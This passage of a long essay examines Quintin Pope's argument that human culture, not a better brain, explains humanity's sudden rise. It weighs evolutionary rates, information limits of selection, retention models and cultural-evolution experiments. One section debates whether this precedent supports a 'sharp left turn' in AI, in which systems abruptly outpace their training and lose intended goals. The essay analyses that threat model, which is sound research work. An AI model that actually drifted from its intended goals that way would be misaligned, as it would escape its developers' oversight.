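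Perreault replied that the animals in this study had generations of about a year, and that the useful question is how fast moths and snails would evolve if they lived as long as people. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural traits evolves faster than human biology, but defended the comparison by arguing that a song's "offspring" are the songs it inspires, which also take about a year to appear. His comparison is fair for studying songs, but Perreault's question is better for the speed version of the argument, which compares what people learn with what selection does to people.

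### Why 50 and 100,000 can both be right

Pope's ratio is 2,000 times as large as Perreault's, but Pope counts steps of learning, while Perreault measures the net change in objects that people made. A great deal of learning doesn't affect measurements such as the length of a spear point. If a village replaces its stone points with iron ones of the same length, Perreault's method registers no change, even if hunting improves greatly. The method would also count a passing fashion for thick pots as rapid change.

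People also have reasons to leave a design alone even when they could improve it. Perreault mentions conformity and the risk of punishment for breaking a group's norms. Boyd and colleagues describe the axes that Europeans brought to North America in the seventeenth century, which had a small, rounded back end. During the eighteenth century, American blacksmiths gradually made this end heavier and flatter, so the axe swung more accurately and could double as a hammer. This modest improvement took at least a century to arise and spread. By Pope's count, five successive smiths, each learning for 20 years, would have made more than six billion updates in that time.

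Some technology moves much faster. Boyd and colleagues note that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 18 months for almost half a century. That works out at about 460,000 darwins, some 200 times what Perreault's artefact line gives for a 50-year interval. (A count of parts isn't quite the same kind of quantity as a length, so I wouldn't lean on the exact ratio.)

Perreault's factor of 50 is probably too low even for ordinary objects. When an artefact changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the locals changed their habits or new people moved in, so his sample may miss the fastest cases. Some of the short-term change in animals may also come from bodies responding directly to food or climate, without genetic change. Both errors would make the measured gap too small. Still, the measurements support everyday artefacts changing tens of times faster than animals,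 while the figure of 100,000 is based on guesses.

### How much information selection can add

Pope's estimate treats a generation of selection as one update. Information theory gives a way to check this assumption. Its unit is the bit, which is enough information to rule out half of the possibilities.

Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) contains a simple version of the calculation. Suppose each pair of parents has 16 children and the population stays the same size, so that on average two of the 16 live to breed. Going from 16 to two takes three halvings:

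log₂(16 / 2) = 3 bits per generation.

Yudkowsky puts the figure for mammals at roughly one bit, because they have fewer young and some deaths are due to chance. The limit applies to the whole species, so a thousand couples with 16 children each don't add 3,000 bits. A summary of the debate on LessWrong traces this point to a paper by R. P. Worden. The same three bits have to cover every trait under selection.

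The same reasoning shows how long a new gene variant needs to spread. If one individual in 1,024 carries it, spreading it to everyone takes ten halvings, or at least ten generations at one bit per generation. Stronger selection spreads the variant faster, but according to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), J. B. S. Haldane showed that it doesn't change the number of deaths required, and Motoo Kimura pointed out that Haldane's measure of those deaths is exactly the information gained.

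Yudkowsky wrote a small simulation to check the argument, but its results did not match the argument. He then withdrew his further calculation that the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes, though he still thought a rate of about one bit per generation agreed with the observed pace of evolution.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a far looser limit. To follow their definition of information, imagine running the same stretch of evolution many times, first without selection and then with it. If the outcomes scatter in the same way both times, selection has added nothing. The more it shifts or narrows the range of outcomes, the more bits it has added. Their limit on the gain in one generation is

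gain ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*.

Here *N* is the size of the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequal the individuals' expected numbers of offspring are. If everyone can expect the same number, *C* is zero and selection adds no information. If half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, *C* is one bit, as in Yudkowsky's rough figure for mammals.

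Hledík and colleagues consider a sexually reproducing population of 10,000 with a *C* of only 0.03. The limit is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. The older reasoning would allow only 0.03 bits per generation from the same inequality.

The difference comes from weak selection. A new variant carried by one of 100 individuals has a 1% chance of taking over by luck alone. If only the carrier could breed, the variant would take over at once, which would add about 6.6 bits of information and require 6.6 bits of selection. A slight advantage raises the variant's chances only a little, but it requires so little selection that it can yield up to 100 times as many bits per unit of selection. Because sexual reproduction reshuffles the variants, selection can slightly favour thousands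 of them at once. In one of the team's simulations, a population of 40 held 88 bits of information spread over 1,000 sites, with less than a tenth of a bit at each.

Hledík and colleagues doubt that human evolution ever reached 600 bits per generation. Some selection was surely strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. Still, Pope's ratio depends heavily on counting a generation as a single update. If selection added 600 useful bits per generation and each brain update that gets passed on added one, culture's lead would shrink from a factor of 126,000 to about 210. This is fairly near Perreault's 50, but only by coincidence, since nobody knows how many useful bits a brain update adds.

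Biologists also disagree on how to measure the information that selection has already put into a genome. The easy method is to count the sites where a change would do harm and assign two bits to each, because DNA has four letters. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a case where this fails badly, a genome of five million letters in which the effect of every letter depends on all the others. A population that starts from a random sequence finds only about 17 improvements before any single change would be harmful. The easy method then gives ten million bits, although selection has changed only about 17 letters and the rest are still random.

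### What the feedback is about

All the bits that selection adds concern reproduction, however many there are. A commenter on Pope's essay notes that, with minor exceptions, evolution cannot pass what an animal observed to its young through genes.

A brain also gets feedback from the difference between what it expected and what its senses report, from pain, and from whether each attempt at a task succeeded. A potter who fires one jar a day for 20 years could get up to about 7,300 bits of information about pottery, even from learning only whether each jar cracked. Over the same 20 years, the 600 bits in Hledík and colleagues' example have to cover teeth, immunity, temperament and everything else that affects reproduction in a population of 10,000.

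Natural selection shaped some of the signals people learn from, such as pain. But how far an arrow falls short doesn't depend on what selection favoured, and the archer can see the distance. Feedback like this lets people correct their ideas even on subjects that never affected how many children their ancestors had.

### A fast learner and a slow learner

Pope's count of updates mixes speed with feedback, because an update only helps if the brain has some signal of which way to change. Comparing two hypothetical learners separates these factors. Both learners belong to communities that preserve what their members find out.

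The fast learner revises its habits twice a second for 20 years, but the only feedback it gets is its number of surviving children. If that number ranges from zero to 15, it carries at most four bits, which the learner has to divide among 1.26 billion revisions. Comparing families would help. Suppose couples average two surviving children and the rest is chance. To detect a habit that raises this average by 5%, the community would have to compare about 1,600 families who have the habit with 1,600 who don't. It could learn this way that a certain root is poisonous or that longer breastfeeding saves infants, but not how to build a rocket, because a slightly better fuel valve has no effect on family size.

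Bacteria come close to being a real example of selection sped up this much. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes goes through about 526,000 generations in 20 years, which exceeds Pope's speedup factor of 100,000. That speed has let bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, which directly affects how many descendants they leave, but they have not developed anything like the study of chemistry. The comparison is imperfect because bacteria also lack brains, but it shows that a very fast process can stay confined to what its score measures.

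The slow learner makes one attempt every 20 years and then sees exactly what went wrong. Astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet are in a similar position. The comet returns about every 76 years, so few of them get to test more than one prediction, but the test shows how many days they were off. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so a community of slow learners as old as our species would have had about 15,000 attempts. With detailed notes on every failure, that could well be enough to build a rocket.

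Speed can make up for poor feedback on small problems. Suppose a kiln design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, which allow about a million designs, and the kiln works only if all 20 are right. A fast learner who tests two designs a second, and finds out only whether each one works, needs at most about six days. A slow learner who tests one design every 20 years, but sees which choices were wrong, gets it right on the second attempt, 20 years after the first. With 40 choices, however, there are about 1.1 trillion designs. The fast learner may need more than 17,000 years, while the slow learner still needs 20.

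Feedback can't fully make up for slowness, because some problems change between attempts. A community that could test only one influenza vaccine every 20 years would learn precisely why the last one had failed, but a different strain would be circulating by then.

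## Models of knowledge that outlives the learner

The fast learner and the slow learner both belonged to communities that preserve discoveries. Most animals have no such community, and Pope thinks this difference almost entirely explains the sudden rise in human abilities.

### Pope's account

Pope holds that animals learned fast long before there were people, but that what each animal learned was lost when it died. Our ancestors' brains gradually became larger or more efficient, and he believes their abilities rose smoothly as a result. This made little difference at first, because what they learned still died with them. Then people began to pass on some of their learning, so children could learn from material that earlier generations had already sorted and simplified. Pope compares this to giving a neural network better training data. The brain itself may hardly have changed at that point,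 but by Pope's arithmetic, passing on even a tiny share of what it learned would far outpace selection. The rise in human capability looks sudden because so much learning had been lost before then.

Critics objected that other animals also pass knowledge on. Pope replied that their channels for doing so are saturated, meaning they already carry about as much as they can. A saturated channel gives every generation the same head start over what its genes alone would provide, which raises the level of knowledge but not the rate at which it grows across generations. Human culture can carry more in each generation than in the one before, so the speed of lifetime learning begins to affect that rate too.

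### How much retention is enough

A small model, meant only as an illustration, makes this exact. Let *K* be what a community knows at the end of a generation, *r* its retention, and *L* the amount that each generation learns for itself. Then

next *K* = *rK* + *L*.

If *r* is below 1, knowledge levels off at *L*/(1 − *r*), where the community forgets as much as it learns. With a retention of 0.99, for example, a community that knows 100*L* forgets one hundredth of it, or *L*, in each generation.

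| Retention | Knowledge levels off at | Generations to get halfway, starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2*L* | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10*L* | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100*L* | 69 |
| 1 | Never; it grows by *L* per generation | – |

Pope's saturated channel differs slightly because it can pass on at most *C*, so knowledge levels off at *L* + *C*. If selection slowly improves the brain and raises *L*, knowledge rises with it and stays *C* higher, which gives the parallel lines Pope describes. A channel that only leaks would multiply *L* instead of adding to it, so better brains would increase knowledge by many times the gain in *L*. Pope's reply therefore requires that other species have a cap on what they can pass on, as well as a tendency to lose it.

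A drop in retention can leave a group without tools it depends on, as happened to the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) describe an epidemic in the 1820s that apparently killed the group's older, most knowledgeable members. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. People remembered the tools but could not work out how to make them, and the population shrank. Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools in about 1862, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

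In the model, even perfect retention gives only steady growth, with each generation adding the same amount. But records of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries can show exponential growth, in which the additions get larger. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) conclude from their own models that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth, which also requires existing culture to make people more creative.

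The small model can include this effect if new learning depends on existing knowledge:

*L* = *a* + *gK*.

Here *a* is what a generation would learn with no inheritance, and *g* measures how much existing knowledge helps it learn more. For example, mathematics helps people discover physics, and better farming can feed more potential inventors. Knowledge now levels off at *a*/(1 − *r* − *g*) if *r* + *g* is less than 1, and otherwise grows without limit.

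Suppose retention is 0.9. If *g* is 0.05, knowledge levels off at 20*a*, and if *g* is 0.09, it levels off at 100*a*. If *g* is 0.1, knowledge grows by *a* every generation without limit. If *g* is 0.12, its long-run growth is 2% per generation, so it doubles about every 700 years if a generation lasts 20 years. People would barely notice this growth during their lifetimes, but after 7,000 years a community that started with no knowledge would have about 51,000*a*.

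Communities on either side of the threshold can therefore consist of nearly identical people, which supports Pope's view that the human rise didn't require a sudden improvement in the brain. However, the threshold depends on how strongly knowledge helps people learn, as well as on how much of it they keep. The model also leaves out how good the knowledge is and whether natural selection would favour the habits that preserve it.

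### Copying without progress

Copying can spread through a species without making its members any fitter on average. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed this with an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Its world is in one of two states, and it can behave in one of two ways. Behaviour that suits the current state adds *b* to a basic fitness of *w*, and the wrong behaviour subtracts *b*. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which either state is equally likely.

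Some snerdwumps investigate the world for themselves. They always get the right answer, but the effort costs them a share *c* of the benefit, so their fitness is *w* + *b*(1 − *c*). Others copy a random member of the previous generation. If copying is free and a share *p* of the population does it, the average fitness of the copiers is

*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

Rogers illustrates this with *w* and *b* both equal to 1, *c* equal to 0.9 and *u* equal to 0.8. Investigators then have a fitness of 1.1. The first few copiers have a fitness of 1.2, because they nearly always copy an investigator, whose information is only one generation old. As copying spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, so their information is older and their fitness falls. It would fall to 1 if everybody copied. Selection stops favouring copying when about 56% of the population does it. Both groups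 then have a fitness of 1.1, the same as the species had before anybody copied.

All the snerdwumps used to behave correctly, but now only three quarters do. What they gain by investigating less exactly balances what they lose through mistakes. Selection has made the population's behaviour fit its surroundings less well, even though nobody's aims have changed. Rogers expects the fit to be worst for skills that are hard to work out alone and easy to copy, such as hunting techniques.

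Boyd and colleagues compare copying to cheating on a test, because a copier avoids the work but adds no answers. They note that Rogers's result still holds if copiers learn from relatives. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age structure to Rogers's model and reports that the result holds there too.

Rogers listed four things the model leaves out, and he did not conclude that human culture is useless. One omission is any way for individuals to improve on what they have copied, without which old knowledge can only decay. Boyd and Richerson answered in 1995, and later restated with Henrich, that culture raises average fitness only if it makes the population better at producing useful information. They describe three ways this can happen.

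People can copy selectively, investigating for themselves only when that is easy and reliable. A hunter who happens to see ice of a certain colour break on a windy day can learn from it, while everyone who missed it copies someone else. This selectivity gives the population better information for less effort.

People can also improve what they copy. Adjusting a reasonably good bow is much easier than designing one from nothing, because about half of all very small random changes to an imperfect design will help, while large random changes usually make it worse. Young people who copy can start from the last maker's bow, whereas the young of an animal that can't copy have to start again from the first crude version, even if their parent improved its own bow throughout its life.

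Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful, even without knowing what makes the difference. In 1824 a respected Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, modeled on a ship's rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied him. They made their rudders badly, hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and found that the hidden version worked. Over the next 50 years, small improvements turned it into the modern kayak keel.

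The retention model assumes that people make at least some improvements to the knowledge they inherit, since each generation adds *L* to it. Rogers's copiers, by contrast, add nothing. Pope's account therefore needs both a way to pass knowledge on and recipients who keep testing and improving it.

### Why a large gain might go unused

In October 2023, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit published a critique of Pope's essay, which won first prize in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Kulveit calls Pope's reading of evolutionary history something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals influence their young in many ways besides passing on genes. Mothers pass on hormones and microbes, some parents teach, and beavers leave dams behind. Ways around the genetic bottleneck have evidently evolved repeatedly. If any species could have gained enormously by passing on more of its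 learning, Kulveit finds it suspicious that only one did.

About a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's cortex fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action. Kulveit infers that monkeys could learn a great deal by watching and that the disadvantages of passing on more knowledge must outweigh the benefits. If so, Pope is wrong to think their channel is full. But Kulveit doesn't estimate the capacity of these neurons, and a response to a familiar action is weak evidence that a monkey can learn an unfamiliar one.

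He also warns against inferring the cause of the human rise from the traits of modern people. Children today absorb far more knowledge than young chimpanzees do, but this talent may be a result of culture, since humans have evolved for about 10,000 generations in surroundings that culture shaped. Similarly, nobody explains the large differences between chihuahuas and wolves by supposing that the chihuahuas' ancestors had a large unused capacity for loyalty.

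A much older paper, Boyd and Richerson's *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (1996), offers a solution to Kulveit's puzzle. Boyd and Richerson agree that animals often learn from one another, and cite a review with 97 examples from foraging alone. But most of this learning can't accumulate. A young monkey that follows its mother ends up where certain foods are common, and may come to eat what she eats without ever watching her do it. Early hominids who spent time near the right stones could each have discovered how to strike off useful flakes in the same way. If one of them then found a better technique, it would have been lost when that hominid died, because the others were learning by using the stones themselves. Improvements accumulate only if the young learn the technique itself by observation.

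The ability to copy has a drawback, and it is most beneficial only once it is common. In one of the paper's models, a skill stays useful until the environment changes. If an individual has a 5% chance of discovering the skill alone, and the environment changes once in 100 generations on average, the ability to copy in this model is about 17 times as valuable when everyone has it as when almost nobody does. The first copiers find hardly any skilled individuals to observe, whereas in a population of copiers the skill gradually spreads to nearly everyone.

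Selection acts on the benefit to the first copiers, so a species may never cross what Boyd and Richerson call an adaptive valley. They suggest our ancestors crossed it by accident. People may first have evolved an understanding of one another's beliefs and goals to predict others' behavior, and only later used it to learn by watching. Enquist and colleagues propose another route, in which individuals first became more inventive and so gave copiers something worth copying.

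Later models also contain a barrier to cumulative culture. In simulations for *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already relied on social learning developed cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 0.85, while populations that began with mostly solitary learners needed almost perfect accuracy. The simulations were deliberately unfavourable to social learning, so the exact thresholds mean little. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) notes that such thresholds are common in these models, but mentions an alternative, cultural attractor theory, in which a tradition can stay stable even if people copy it loosely, because their minds tend to reconstruct it in the same form.

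Improving knowledge may also benefit others more than the individual who does it. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a computer tournament between programs that decided when to learn something new and when to refine what they already had. Refined behaviour brought higher payoffs, but refining did not generally benefit the program that did it. Programs that refined only in certain conditions did best while behaviour was still improving, and simple copiers did best once others had refined it.

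These models make it much less suspicious that the gain went unused, though they don't show which barrier held back other species. Pope's essay explains why lifetime learning could have so large an effect once its results survived, and the valley explains why those results might have kept disappearing for so long.

### A wider channel or a new search

Kulveit suggests an alternative to Pope's account, in which ancestral humans, like other animals, may have passed on as much learning as was worthwhile until something else made it worthwhile to pass on more. He suggests this was culture, which he regards as a second evolutionary process. Like an epidemic, an idea spreads if each person who holds it passes it to more than one other person on average. Once some ideas could do this, their variants began to compete. This competition acted as a search across many brains, and it continued after those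 people died. It found advantages that genetic evolution had not, such as cooking fires, language and trade between specialists.

Pope argues that humans needed to pass on more information, but they may instead have needed one particular piece of it. Kulveit imagines a world where anyone who exactly repeats a certain 128 bits, the equivalent of 16 typed characters, can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Our ancestors could have had ample capacity to pass on the spell for a million years before anyone discovered it, and then changed abruptly once someone did. Kulveit argues that nobody knows enough to rule out that human history went this way, though he doesn't claim it did. He also argues that such a world is far more prone to sudden jumps than one where the capacity to pass on information grows gradually.

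Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, replied that none of the animal channels can carry much general knowledge of the world without symbolic language. In his view, civilisation began when people passed on enough new information to make up for the knowledge lost when others died, which is close to the threshold in the retention model. Kulveit answered that language supports his side, because it is more like new software than more data. A telephone line can carry much more than a voice call uses, and adding a modem at each end makes that capacity available overnight without changing the wire.

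Pope responded that his main point was that brains learned much faster than selection did, and that humans could exploit this difference only once. This point did not depend on why humans in particular became so good at passing on knowledge. Many other conditions, such as not living entirely in water, may also have been necessary. Kulveit complained that the theory was becoming harder to refute as it became more general, and asked whether the energy stored in wood would also count if any untapped resource will do.

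Measuring only how fast knowledge grows can't settle this dispute. In the retention model, a community with *r* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.12 grows at the same rate as one with *r* = 0.99 and *g* = 0.03, because the rate depends only on *r* + *g*. The first forgets more but makes better use of what it knows. A wider channel mainly raises *r*, a better collective search mainly raises *g*, and language probably raises both.

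Retention can't exceed 1, so a species can make that gain only once, as Pope says, but *g* has no such limit in the model.

### Generating, selecting and accumulating

Byrnes argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that a community makes progress only if it generates and shares ideas, selects the ones that work, and keeps building on those. Biological evolution does the same through variation, selection and further variation on what survived. Byrnes criticizes Pope for discussing only the first of these three ingredients. In his reconstruction of Pope's argument, humans transmit a great deal of information and other animals transmit very little. Language models resemble humans in this respect, so the models will not make a comparable jump in capability.

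Discarding unsound ideas can help a pupil more than doubling the pupil's capacity to learn. Suppose a pupil can learn 100 ideas, and one in ten of the ideas in circulation is sound. The pupil will learn about ten sound ideas, or 20 if the pupil's capacity doubles. But if the community first discards eight of every nine unsound ideas, half of what remains is sound, and the pupil will learn about 50 sound ideas with the original capacity.

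Selection has a lasting effect only if its results enter the permanent store. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a healthy science removes discredited ideas from its textbooks before the next generation reads them. The ability to judge ideas can also improve. Byrnes observes that people who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important, even if nobody gives them the answers.

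Byrnes's charge against Pope is somewhat too strong. Pope describes science as improving humanity's "training data" as well as expanding it, and he says that a learner must be able to tell its good work from its bad. But he treats this mostly as something brains already do, and attributes the historical change to transmission. If people also became better at judging ideas as their culture grew, the human rise had a second cause, which continued after knowledge began to outlive the people who held it. This second cause belongs to *g* in the retention model, and it is why Byrnes expects humans to keep transforming their circumstances.

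### If the cause is missing from AI

Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and it doesn't apply to AI development, then human evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI and shouldn't be used even as an illustration of one. He compares it to a car company whose vehicles sometimes explode because it is run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about their own fire risk from those explosions. He thinks AI developers would have to set up their training just as absurdly to repeat what happened in evolution.

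He also argues, about human aims, that each person learns afresh from birth, so people today were not trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. He concludes that ancient and modern humans are the results of two training runs on different data, so their different behaviour doesn't show how a single trained system would react to new surroundings.

Kulveit accepts the form of Pope's main inference but rejects its first premise. He thinks nobody understands what happened when culture began, so nobody can say that the same cause is missing from AI. He also distrusts other strong conclusions that people draw from the evolutionary precedent.

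The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the inference itself. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people had deliberately maximised their genetic fitness, everybody would count that as some reason to expect AI to develop gradually and keep its intended goals. What actually happened must then count at least slightly the other way. He adds that almost no historical comparison would meet Pope's standard, since the exact causes are never all the same. On the aims of modern people, he replies that if everything depends on the details of each new training run, developers who keep changing those details have little reason to feel safe.

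Mowshowitz is right about evidence in general, but Pope can answer that his argument already accounts for the special cause. One hypothesis is that open-ended learners usually outpace whatever shaped them, and another is that they do so only when the shaping process has been discarding nearly all their learning. If both made the human jump in capability equally likely, the jump would not be evidence for either. If the first gave it a probability of 90% and the second 50%, the jump would nearly double the odds in favour of the first. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well the loss of learning predicts the jump, and animals lost their learning for hundreds of millions of years without one.

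Pope's later position is that this loss was necessary for the jump but not sufficient. Its being necessary would be enough for his conclusion, but a single history can show only that a jump followed a long period of lost learning, not that a jump requires one. In the retention model, a learner that has always kept everything (*r* = 1) gains the same amount of knowledge each generation while *g* is zero. If its knowledge then begins to help it learn and *g* rises to 0.5, its growth rate approaches 50% per generation, although its retention hasn't changed.

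Pope accepts that something like this could happen if AI systems contributed to AI research. He considers it a different mechanism from the human one and expects it to be less abrupt and easier to study in advance. Mowshowitz thinks it is much the same mechanism, because people also used what they knew to work out how to teach others.

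## Experiments with apes, children and adults, and the record of stone tools

Chimpanzees also learn far faster than natural selection works, so speed alone can't set people apart. Psychologists have looked for the difference by giving people and other animals the same problems, and archaeologists by counting the steps needed to make stone tools.

### Toddlers and apes

In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared chimpanzees and orangutans with two-and-a-half-year-old children on tests about the physical and social worlds. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* lists 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests and far better than either ape species on the social ones.

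If the human rise had begun with a better all-purpose brain, we might expect toddlers to lead on both the physical and the social tests. A lead on only the social tests fits the accumulation version, since a species needs social skills to pass knowledge on. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so their tie with the toddlers on the physical tests doesn't compare the two species at the same stage of life. The tests may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. Tests that barely separate a baboon from a chimpanzee could easily miss a difference in physical reasoning between a chimpanzee and a child.

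In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage took a longer series of actions than the last and released a better reward, so group members could build on one another's solutions. The more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or capuchins. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* adds that the children did a great deal of teaching, imitating and sharing, which the researchers did not observe in the other two species.

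The original experiment didn't include children who faced the box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* added that comparison and found that children can reach the last stage without any social support. The disagreement is about what counts as cumulative culture. The box qualifies if each solution only has to build on an earlier one, but not under a stricter definition that requires a result nobody could have invented alone. The accumulation version needs the stricter definition, because if every child could reach the last stage unaided, learning from others would save time without giving the group any ability its members lacked.

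Apes are also less ready than children to give up a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way of getting a token out of a box and let it become routine. A high-ranking female then demonstrated a quicker way. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked, but most of those who watched her switched after the researchers made the old method much less efficient. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on 167 American children aged three to five, and most of them switched to the better method. The chimpanzees retained what they had learned so faithfully that an improvement had little chance of replacing it.

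### A better wheel without a better theory

People can pass on a technique without knowing why it works. An experiment at the Catholic University of Lille tested whether they can also improve a technique without understanding it. The researchers asked 140 people, mostly students, to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and each weight could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements.

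Two properties determine how fast such a wheel rolls. It turns more easily if its weights are close to the hub, giving it a low moment of inertia. It also starts faster if it is slightly unbalanced, with its centre of mass above the axle and toward the downhill side. But moving a weight outward to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to turn.

The participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, saw the wheel's speed after every one, and passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next person. Part of their pay depended on how well the next person did. Afterwards, everyone saw ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast.

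| 14 chains without written theories | First person | Fifth person |
|---|---|---|
| Time to roll down the track, last attempt | About 29 seconds | About 25 seconds |
| Correct answers out of ten | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The best possible wheel takes about 23 seconds, so the chains achieved roughly 70% of the improvement still available after the first person. Their understanding did not improve, and their scores stayed a little above the 3.3 correct answers expected from guessing.

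In 14 other chains, people could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, while 32 received one that covered a single property and 18 received something irrelevant. Inheriting a theory about inertia alone narrowed what people tried, and they mostly built balanced wheels with the weights close to the hub. They then did better than others on questions about inertia and worse on questions about the centre of mass.

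So accumulation can happen without insight, at least on a problem of this size. But the participants had plenty of feedback, because each attempt gave an exact time within about half a minute. In Byrnes's terms, they had excellent evidence from outside and needed little judgement of their own. They did use some judgement, concentrating on promising arrangements instead of placing the weights at random, and the researchers think this sped up progress. That seems right, since each chain made only 25 attempts at a problem with more than 20,000 possible answers.

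Nobody in the experiment worked alone for 25 attempts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from handing the wheel on and how much from more practice.

Other researchers doubt that understanding matters so little. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* cites a second study with the same kind of wheel, in which understanding the device helped people improve it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique blindly will keep succeeding while circumstances stay the same, but if the usual material runs out, they need to know why the technique worked in order to adapt it.

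This objection matters for the sharp left turn because prediction (b) is about domains the learner has never encountered. Trial and retention could plausibly refine a bow over many generations, since every hunt tests the bow. A Moon rocket has far more parts than a wheel with four weights, each test is very expensive, and the engineers had to calculate a lot before the first launch.

### Choosing whom to copy

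The people in Lille could see how fast each inherited wheel had been. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested what happens when learners can't see how well their teachers did.

In one online experiment, 3,450 people each tried to find the hidden order of six pictures. A participant picked two pictures at a time, and the pair swapped places if it was in the wrong order. Participants earned more money for finding the full order with fewer comparisons. The first generation worked alone. In each of the next 11 generations, each person learned from up to three members of the previous generation. In ten populations, learners could see the scores of possible teachers and choose among them. In ten others, which started from the same first generations, the scores stayed hidden.

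Two methods became common, and computer scientists already have names for both:

- *Selection sort* compares the first picture with each of the others, then the second with each of the rest, and so on. It always takes the same 15 comparisons, so it is easy to teach.
- *Gnome sort* moves a picture back along the row, one neighbour at a time, until it no longer swaps, and then returns to where it left off. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but what to do next depends on what has just happened, which makes it hard to describe and to follow.

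Among the 150 people who worked alone, 26 found selection sort and 20 found gnome sort. Selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations in which scores were hidden. When learners could choose by score, gnome sort came to dominate eight of ten populations, and more than half of the participants used it by the last two generations. The people who worked alone scored an average of 0.33 out of a maximum of 1. In the last four generations, the average was 0.43 with hidden scores and 0.51 with visible ones.

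Gnome sort survived even though most attempts to pass it on failed. Only about 35% of the people who learned from a high performer became high performers themselves. If each learner had a single teacher, a skilled person would need about three pupils to leave one skilled successor. With random teachers, the average person would have one pupil, and the skill would dwindle unless people kept rediscovering it. Visible scores send more pupils to the people worth copying. (The real learners could have three teachers, so this is only a rough picture.)

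Thompson and colleagues also ran a comparison that the wheel experiment lacked, letting some people work alone for 52 attempts, as many as four generations would have had in total. These people did worse than those who could choose their teachers, but better than those with hidden scores. Continued practice by one person therefore helped more than inheriting knowledge from random predecessors.

Together, the two experiments distinguish the effects of feedback from those of understanding. The wheels improved although their makers understood them poorly, because every maker could see which designs had been fast. When scores were hidden, learners still received feedback on their own attempts but could no longer tell good inherited methods from bad ones, and their populations drifted toward whatever was easiest to teach. Feedback therefore helps people both with their own attempts and in deciding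 what to inherit.

Copying high scorers is itself a form of selection, and a rather blind one, because the copier need not know what makes a method good. It differs from natural selection mainly in its criterion. These learners chose teachers by how well they sorted pictures, not by how many children they had. This gives some support to the feedback version, though neither experiment included people whose only feedback was the size of their families.

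*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews work of this kind and concludes that culture can accumulate without accurate understanding as long as people copy successful solutions selectively. It also reports that groups accumulate more when they are larger or have teaching or language. But the chains described here ran for only 5 to 12 generations, on puzzles that one clever person could solve in an afternoon. They show how improvements can build up over a few steps, but provide little evidence about whether the process would continue for a thousand.

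### Learning what one could not discover

Two studies published on 6 March 2024 suggest that some animals other than humans can learn from others something they could not have worked out for themselves. Many researchers used to think that only humans could do this.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box with sugar solution under a lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. Even trained bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Yet when untrained bees foraged beside a trained one, five out of 15 learned the whole sequence, although they never received a reward for the first step.

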